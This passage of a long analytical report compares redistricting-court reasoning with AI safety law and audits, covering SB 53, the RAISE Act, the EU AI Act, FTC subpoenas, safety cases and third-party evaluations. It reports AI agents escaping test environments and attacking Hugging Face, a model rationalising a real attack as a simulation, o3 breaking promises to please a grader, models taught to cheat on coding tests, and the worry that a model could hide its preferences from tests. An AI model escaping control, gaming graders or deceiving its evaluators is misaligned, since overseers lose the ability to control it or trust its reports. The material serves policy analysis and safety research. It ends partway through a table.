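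OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's defense resembled South Carolina's in *Alexander*, where the state defended its map with a partisan aim that its published criteria left out.

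Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, someone still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not prove the model lacked the ability, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work.

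Much then depends on the burden of proof. In a lawsuit under SB 53, the state would normally have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework. If the evidence about autonomy was evenly balanced, OpenAI would win under a framework that required safeguards only for autonomous models, but the evidence would count against it under one that required safeguards unless OpenAI could rule autonomy out. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, it had a large say in who would carry that burden.

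Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### New York, and the attempt to override both states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duty, according to the law firm Davis Polk, is for large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law and adopted the same two-tier coverage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

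The larger difference is that New York has a regulator that can add detail to the law's requirements. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to specify more of what a framework must contain, leaving companies less room to write their own standard.

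Federal officials may override both laws before that happens. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

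An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so agencies have to persuade a court or Congress has to act. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws, and in late November it was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

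### Europe: a regulator that can test the model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, a company can argue that its model is an exception, but it must substantiate the argument.

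The Act doesn't explain in detail how to carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission (2025) tells companies that they can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply. A company that doesn't follow an approved code or a recognized technical standard must show that it complies in another adequate way.

Here too the company writes its own framework, which it must reassess at least every 12 months. It also sets its own *risk acceptance criteria*, the rules for deciding whether a model's risks are low enough to release it. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for measurable tiers of risk, defined mainly by what the model can do, but it sets no maximum probability of harm. The company's assessment should also take into account the software that others may build around the model and the computing power available to run it,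 because both can change how well the safeguards work.

Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a safety and security report, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to asking for a safety case. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

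The Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. Even for a company with €500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is roughly fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

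So the Commission can question a company's acceptance criteria, while California's attorney general can mostly ask only whether the company followed them. But the Commission has no official number to compare those criteria with. If it decides that a company accepted too much risk, it will have to answer a version of Chief Justice Roberts's question about partisan advantage in *Rucho*, which is how much is too much.

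### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it began using that power to investigate AI safety. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands, sent on October 14, ran to more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. They asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel executives to testify and to send demands to third-party AI organizations.

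The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares a company's claims with the facts. The FTC must prove that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. But the FTC's long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertised a model as safe without adequate testing could therefore lose even if the FTC never proved that the model was dangerous. A published framework could be used against the company in the same way if customers relied on its promises.

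A company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC can still call the company's conduct unfair, but it must prove that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. The law sets no numerical threshold for substantial harm.

### California's suit against OpenAI

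State attorneys general make similar claims under state law. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A month later, on November 16, California filed a suit about the safety of OpenAI's experiments.

According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control. It also alleges that the company missed earlier signs of escape, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the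 attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

SB 53 does not fit an attack like this well. Its duty to report a "critical safety incident" mostly applies when someone has died or been injured, or when the harm is catastrophic. A cyberattack that caused no such harm would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The complaint's title page cites two older, broader laws. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements and unlawful business practices, and the public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. Neither depends on a model's size or on what its developer put in a framework, so both might survive a federal law that overrode only state AI statutes.

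The state must prove its case, but OpenAI holds most of the records. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also says the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without those details, because it could come from a thousand experiments or ten million, and OpenAI's definition of losing control may not match the state's. A redistricting expert would have the same problem if told that a map was more partisan than 80 others but not how many maps the program had drawn.

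A judge will probably decide most of these questions without a jury, as in the redistricting cases. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under the unfair-competition law.

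## How would an AI safety case fare under the questions these judges asked?

California's suit against OpenAI depends largely on what the company told the public about its precautions. A safety case must also give a company's reasons for calling a system safe. A judge could question each reason the way judges have questioned redistricting experts.

### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case has three parts. The *claim* is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The *evidence* includes test results, monitoring records and expert opinions. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones.

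Suppose a company claims that its chatbot can't help an amateur break into a bank's network, and its evidence is that the chatbot failed 50 hacking exercises. For those failures to support the claim, the company must show that the exercises were no harder than a real break-in, that the testers tried as hard as a criminal would to get useful answers, and that the chatbot performed as well as it could.

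*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Two papers from 2024 helped bring the idea to advanced AI. *Safety cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) described a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) said it was largely unclear what one would look like for the most capable models.

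Researchers have since written templates for several kinds of argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes between them. In an *inability* argument, the company says that the system can't cause the harm. In a *control* argument, it says that the system could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, it says that the system could cause the harm but can be trusted not to.

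### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes an inability argument. One of the four catastrophic risks it covers is that a model could carry out research and development (R&D) by itself, which might speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or help an AI with dangerous goals. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not carry out R&D by itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked the argument claim by claim. The table summarizes the main verdicts in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

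| Anthropic's claim | Main support | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | A staff survey about AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early sign for other fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to call the risk low for now | Full automation is the danger to watch for | Significant issues | Uncertain |
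| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | The two claims above | Significant issues | Yes |

Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest extra tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five did not choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Anthropic contacted those five; four then put the chance below 50 percent, and the fifth never answered directly. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

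METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because it had measured the model's abilities itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Much of the evidence METR relied on arrived after the release, so a regulator who had to decide beforehand would have depended far more on the survey. METR also worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. This gave METR more reason to soften criticisms than to invent them, which makes its criticisms easier to trust.

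The second claim has held up least well. METR objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

### Compared with what?

Anthropic's report rates each risk in two ways. The marginal rating covers the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The absolute rating covers the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The choice of comparison can greatly change a result even when nobody disputes the data.

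Suppose a company tests whether its model helps amateurs with one step in planning a biological attack. Thirty percent of the amateurs who use the model succeed. Other groups try the same step with a rival company's model, with web search, or with no help.

| Comparison group | Success rate | What the company's model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10% | 20 points |
| Web search | 25% | 5 points |
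| A rival's model | 28% | 2 points |

All three answers are correct, just as 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 were both correct for the same map in the nine-cell state. A group using web search is usually the best baseline for measuring what the model would change, since few attackers would do without the internet. But search engines now show AI-written answers, so that group may already get help from AI. SB 53 doesn't let a company subtract help from other foundation models, so testers would need to switch off the AI answers in search results. Companies do run trials of this kind, and Anthropic lists two in biology for its Claude Mythos Preview model.

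Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in them to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Meta's framework counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two available models could each enable the same harm, neither would count as critical.

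Such clauses have a sensible rationale, because if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one model burden its developer heavily and may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues point out that this argument holds for deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The argument fails for accidents such as dangerous health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models. A company must also judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, though it may struggle to measure its own.

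Small increases can also add up. Suppose web search gives a 25 percent success rate and a rule forbids any model that adds 5 points or more to the best tool already available. Five models in a row could each add 4 points without breaking the rule, and the last would have a success rate of 45 percent, 20 points above web search. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this effect and recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use.

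In *Callais* the U.S. Supreme Court took its baseline from the state's own aims, including partisan ones, so a state that wants more Republican seats has less to explain. A company that measures itself against competitors benefits in a similar way, because its wish to keep up with them becomes part of the standard. The company's baseline is looser in one respect, because a state has to choose its own criteria, while under these clauses the least careful competitor can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, but its standard could still fall to just above that rival's level. Anthropic's absolute rating avoids the problem because a competitor's carelessness can't improve it.

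### How much is too much?

Chief Justice Roberts asked in *Rucho* how far from the median a map could be before it became unlawful. The same question applies to a safety case, and the answer may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 10 points over web search, and each group in the hypothetical trial had 40 testers. The measured difference is 5 points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to 25. A company required to show that its model is under the limit would fail, as would a regulator required to show that it is over. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, the trial would need about 1,250 testers in each group.

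When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them anyway. A judge could work with a rule like that because it specifies that the developer loses when the evidence is unclear.

The February ratings are harder to use because they are words. Anthropic called the risk from automated R&D "very low" and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low," with substantial uncertainty. The survey behind the first rating can't support "very low," because all 16 employees could have ticked "<50%" even if each thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%," or letting people enter any percentage.

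SB 53 and Anthropic's report also use the word "catastrophic" differently. The statute applies it to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while the report reserves it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic says it deals with legal definitions in separate documents. A California court therefore can't tell from a "very low" rating in the report whether the risk was low under the statute.

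Later in 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low." It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Admitting this counts in the company's favor, but without numbers an outsider can't tell how far the estimate moved.

### What else could explain the answers?

The challengers in *Alexander* lost because they had not ruled out party as an explanation for the map. A company making an inability argument has to rule out other reasons why its tests found no danger. The testers might have used the model badly, the tests might have been unlike the real task, or the model might have performed below its ability.

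METR found several ways that Anthropic's method of questioning employees could also explain the survey's results. The survey began by telling employees that it was a main input into whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." Anthropic then went back only to the five employees whose answers implied more risk. An expert who rechecked only the simulations that hurt his side would bias his results in the same way, even if every correction was right. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it had only summaries of those conversations.

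The headline result also depends on how one counts. At first, 11 of the 16 employees put the chance below 50 percent. After the follow-up, 15 did, and Anthropic's summary implied that all 16 did. A redistricting expert would report all three counts and explain why they preferred one. Anthropic had disclosed the five dissenting answers in an earlier document, but not that one person never gave a direct answer. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

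*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* offers a way to look for such problems before publication. Its checklist of "defeaters," or reasons an argument might fail, includes a failure to look for evidence against the claim.

### One thing a judge can check

*Callais* now requires an alternative map, which gives a judge one concrete thing to check. Safety claims have no exact equivalent. If a model carries out an attack even once, the claim that it can't is false, but a failed attempt shows only that the one attempt failed.

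A company can still give concrete examples of failure. Anthropic privately showed METR mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made, and METR said that this and other unpublished information was meaningful evidence of lower risk. A judge could more easily understand a research task that the model got wrong than a survey. But the company would choose the examples, much as challengers can search thousands of maps for one that suits them. The examples would be stronger evidence if outsiders chose the tasks in advance and checked that the model had the tools a real user would have.

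A company's failure to offer a demonstration is more telling than the missing map was in Texas. The Texas challengers had only a few weeks, while a developer has the model, the test records and the staff, so a judge could reasonably ask why an obvious test is missing. The reason may be innocent, such as the danger of publishing instructions for a weapon, but the company could show those results to a regulator in private.

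### What did the company know?

Intent matters for the company because SB 53 exempts false statements about catastrophic risk that are reasonable and made in good faith. Statistics help little in showing intent. In North Carolina, the mapmaker's spreadsheets were better evidence of his motives than any ensemble could be, and a company's messages and logs would likewise be better evidence of its intent.

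A letter from Rep. Casar's office says that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest of several incidents occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. It also says that the company's Mythos 5 model recognized that publishing a package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, which suggests that Anthropic didn't yet know about the April incident. Even so, a court could ask whether it was reasonable to trust monitoring that had missed it.

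The other disclosure appeared in Anthropic's August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. The February report had listed such filters among the protections for Anthropic's stronger models. If its writers knew of the gap then, the omission looks misleading. If they didn't, it was a mistake, and the question is whether they should have checked. The date on an internal email could settle whether they knew.

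### Did the model keep its promise because it was honest?

Intent also matters for the model itself. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well in tests, but a model that has learned to do whatever earns a high score will also behave well when the tests reward good behavior. Good intent and score-seeking then predict the same results, just as race and party often predict the same district lines.

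In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI, found a way to separate them. In *reinforcement learning*, an automated *grader* scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where a belief is whatever the model treats as true when it acts.

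Their method changes the belief and checks whether the behavior changes:

1. Generate thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
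4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, because the model might then just imitate that AI. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore needed two opposing parties.

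In the test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping its word and finishing a coding task. Each motive predicts a different pair of choices:

| Model's motive | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Please the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
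| Please the leadership | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Be honest regardless | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Finish the task regardless | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |

The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Changing this belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. The late version fits the first row of the table well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

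The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four saved versions of o3, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

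To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. A fairer check used models from another organization, Redwood Research, which had trained them in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

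These results come from one company's training run, and the versions tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also depends on the fake documents changing only the intended beliefs, which the researchers did not check broadly. They had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked, so finding no effect in a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't adopt the beliefs. A company could therefore use the test to find a problem, but a clean result would only weakly support a claim that its model is honest.

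Even so, researchers can produce a kind of evidence about a model that no redistricting expert can produce about a legislature. They can copy the model, change one of its beliefs and have it choose again, so they can create a situation in which two motives lead to different choices. Chen and Duchin could hold party constant and look for a remaining effect of race, but in Justice Kagan's circular district there would have been nothing left to find.

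### Should companies write safety cases at all?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Anthropic's survey gives this worry some support, since its wording pointed employees toward the answer the company expected. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, starting at the design stage. They share part of the concern, because in their view most AI safety cases so far start too late, when the model is finished and the developer wants to release it. Specialists call a document that merely approves a decision already made "paper safety." An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

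British military practice requires engineers to keep reassessing a system until they retire it. Feakins and colleagues therefore reject the objection that a developer needs only one compelling argument and can then stop testing. They say Bowen and colleagues hold this view because they misread that practice.

Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the company's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. The redistricting record supports reviewing both. In Utah, Judge Gibson learned from Chen, the opposing expert, that Trende's maps split counties too often.

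Safety cases might also take too long to give enough confidence, and companies could then ignore their promises to write them. For this reason, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that company policies require safety cases only after developers have published the first ones.

The hardest objection to answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that engineers in mature fields assess systems, such as bridges, that can't interfere with the assessment. Anthropic's February argument about sabotage tried to answer this objection with a separate claim that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the tests of its own alignment. That claim needs new evidence for each more capable model. The contrastive method may help provide that evidence,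 but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that it will keep working, because a future model might notice the planted beliefs and hide its real preferences.

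## What do the contests between redistricting experts suggest for AI audits?

A company that writes its own safety case also chooses which weaknesses to look for. In a redistricting case, the other side can hire a second expert, who has an incentive to find what the first one missed. AI companies rarely face an opponent like that unless someone sues them, so outsiders usually check their claims only when the companies invite them to.

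### Who examines the models now

Few organizations test the most advanced models with the developers' cooperation. METR and Apollo Research are private, as is Irregular, which specializes in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on such assessments. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

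Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most private evaluation. METR relies on donations, although companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they sell usage. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. Those who see a model before release usually have a few weeks with it at most, and sometimes only days. Evaluators' contracts are usually confidential, so readers of an evaluation can't tell what the evaluator agreed to leave out.

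The same evaluator can work under different terms. Anthropic could veto METR's review of its February risk report. For METR's Frontier Risk Report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders check a company's safety claims against confidential records and examine the whole company as well as its models. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet do the work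 the top two levels require.

Under their plan, auditors would also choose their own methods and commit to their questions and pass marks before seeing results. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Many of the listed contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they would gain from a larger market for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine its drawbacks.

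### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that gave outsiders specific results to debate. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

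GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. In April, the best model had completed AISI's earlier and much easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

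Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 78 percent on this network. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. The conditions leave more room for argument:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the test says little about what a member of the public could do.
- No security team was watching the network.
- A setup error gave the model a head start.

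These conditions matter only if changing them would change the result, as with the aims that a redistricting simulation leaves out. AISI could find out by correcting the error, adding defenders and running the test again.

A second evaluator, Irregular, ran different tests of GPT-6 Astra, using real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Both evaluators found a large jump between the two models, but someone could still alarm or reassure a judge by choosing whether to quote AISI's perfect score or Irregular's zero in the Elite category.

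Which result matters more depends on the claim. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. AISI's test bears most directly on the second criterion. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof.

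Evaluators also create risks. During a routine AISI hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Attackers also stole one of METR's access keys, but it worked only for public models, and METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can cite such incidents, sometimes rightly, as a reason to limit access.

### What may employees tell an auditor?

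An audit that goes beyond testing a model depends on what the company's staff will say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

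Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. The researchers' letter says that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

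The two accounts partly overlap, since Korbak could have been doing his job and still have broken a rule about what to share. An outsider who doesn't know what he sent can't judge whether the rule was reasonable. Whichever account is right, other employees may now say less to an auditor.

Courts handle this problem by compelling evidence. The challengers in North Carolina got Hofeller's spreadsheets with a subpoena, and lawyers can question a reluctant mapmaker under oath. METR has no such powers. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it, but outside evaluators aren't among the listed recipients. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels through which employees can report to auditors. A contract could also state which staff may speak to the auditor and about what, so that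 the company couldn't later object to a conversation it had authorized.

### The expert who picks the data

Even a candid and well-informed expert has to choose which data to use. Tam Cho and Cain (2024), in *Deploying Trustworthy AI in the Courtroom*, argue that experts in redistricting cases can reach the conclusion their clients want by choosing which elections to analyze. Wendy Tam Cho, as an expert for Pennsylvania's legislators, had criticized Chen's simulations, and Bruce Cain is a political scientist at Stanford. Their main example is Chen's 2013 work with Jonathan Rodden on Florida.

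| | Journal article | Expert report for a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Election used to score maps | President, 2000 | President, 2008 |
| Republican share of the two-party vote | 50% | 48.6% |
| Most common result in the simulations | 16 of 25 districts lean Republican | 13 of 27 districts lean Republican |
| Conclusion about the real map | Could not show that it was a gerrymander | It was a gerrymander |

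Tam Cho and Cain describe the two conclusions as directly opposed. But the article examined the 2002 map, and a map with 27 districts must date from after the 2010 census, so both conclusions could be right. In a 2018 Ohio case, Tam Cho used the elections closest to the redistricting because the mapmakers would have had those results. By that standard, the 2008 election was the better choice for the newer Florida map.

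In this example, the choice still lowered the share of Republican districts in the typical simulated map from 64 percent to 48 percent, and a lower baseline makes any Republican map look more extreme.

Their second example is the study that found Democrats would win all nine of Massachusetts's House seats under any map. The study used presidential and Senate elections but left out races for governor. Republicans won three of those races between 2002 and 2018, once with two thirds of the vote. Tam Cho and Cain object that the researchers made a strong claim without defending the omission, though they don't claim that races for governor predict congressional votes better.

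Courts could limit disputes over data by adopting a default set, such as all statewide races from the last two election cycles. An expert who preferred other data would have to explain why and show the results with both sets. Judges could also ask for results across a range of elections, or have the two sides agree on the data before anyone runs the analysis.

AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide how much computing a model may use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit changes measured capability, so an evaluator can make a model look weaker by stopping it early. Reporting results at both a default limit and higher limits would show when this had happened. But the choice of default can also skew results. Utah's legislature wrote a default for congressional maps that rejected nearly every map giving Democrats a seat. Publishing both sets of results offers some protection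 against a bad default, because readers can see when the conclusion depends on it.

### Qualified people will disagree

Standard data would remove only some of the disagreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. The team compared the two pairs' preferences, so partners persuading each other would not by itself raise the measured agreement.

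Before discussion, the estimated agreement was 53 percent, barely better than chance. After discussion, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, it was 68 percent. The team then kept only the 92 comparisons in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement rose to 77 percent. For the 50 comparisons in which another researcher had scored both proposals, it was 83 percent.

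Some researchers had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix, but others disagreed about whether a technique would work, and discussion often can't settle that. The 77 percent figure is also favorable because the team had already removed the close calls.

Judging a research idea is different from judging whether a system is safe. Auditors would probably agree more often about a measured result, such as 12 break-ins in 12 runs, than about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is usually the final question in a safety case.

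Disagreement matters most when a company can choose among auditors. Suppose that 23 percent of qualified auditors would approve a system that the rest would reject, and that they decide independently. The 23 percent comes from TASTE and is only illustrative.

| How the auditor is chosen | Chance of an approval |
|---|---|
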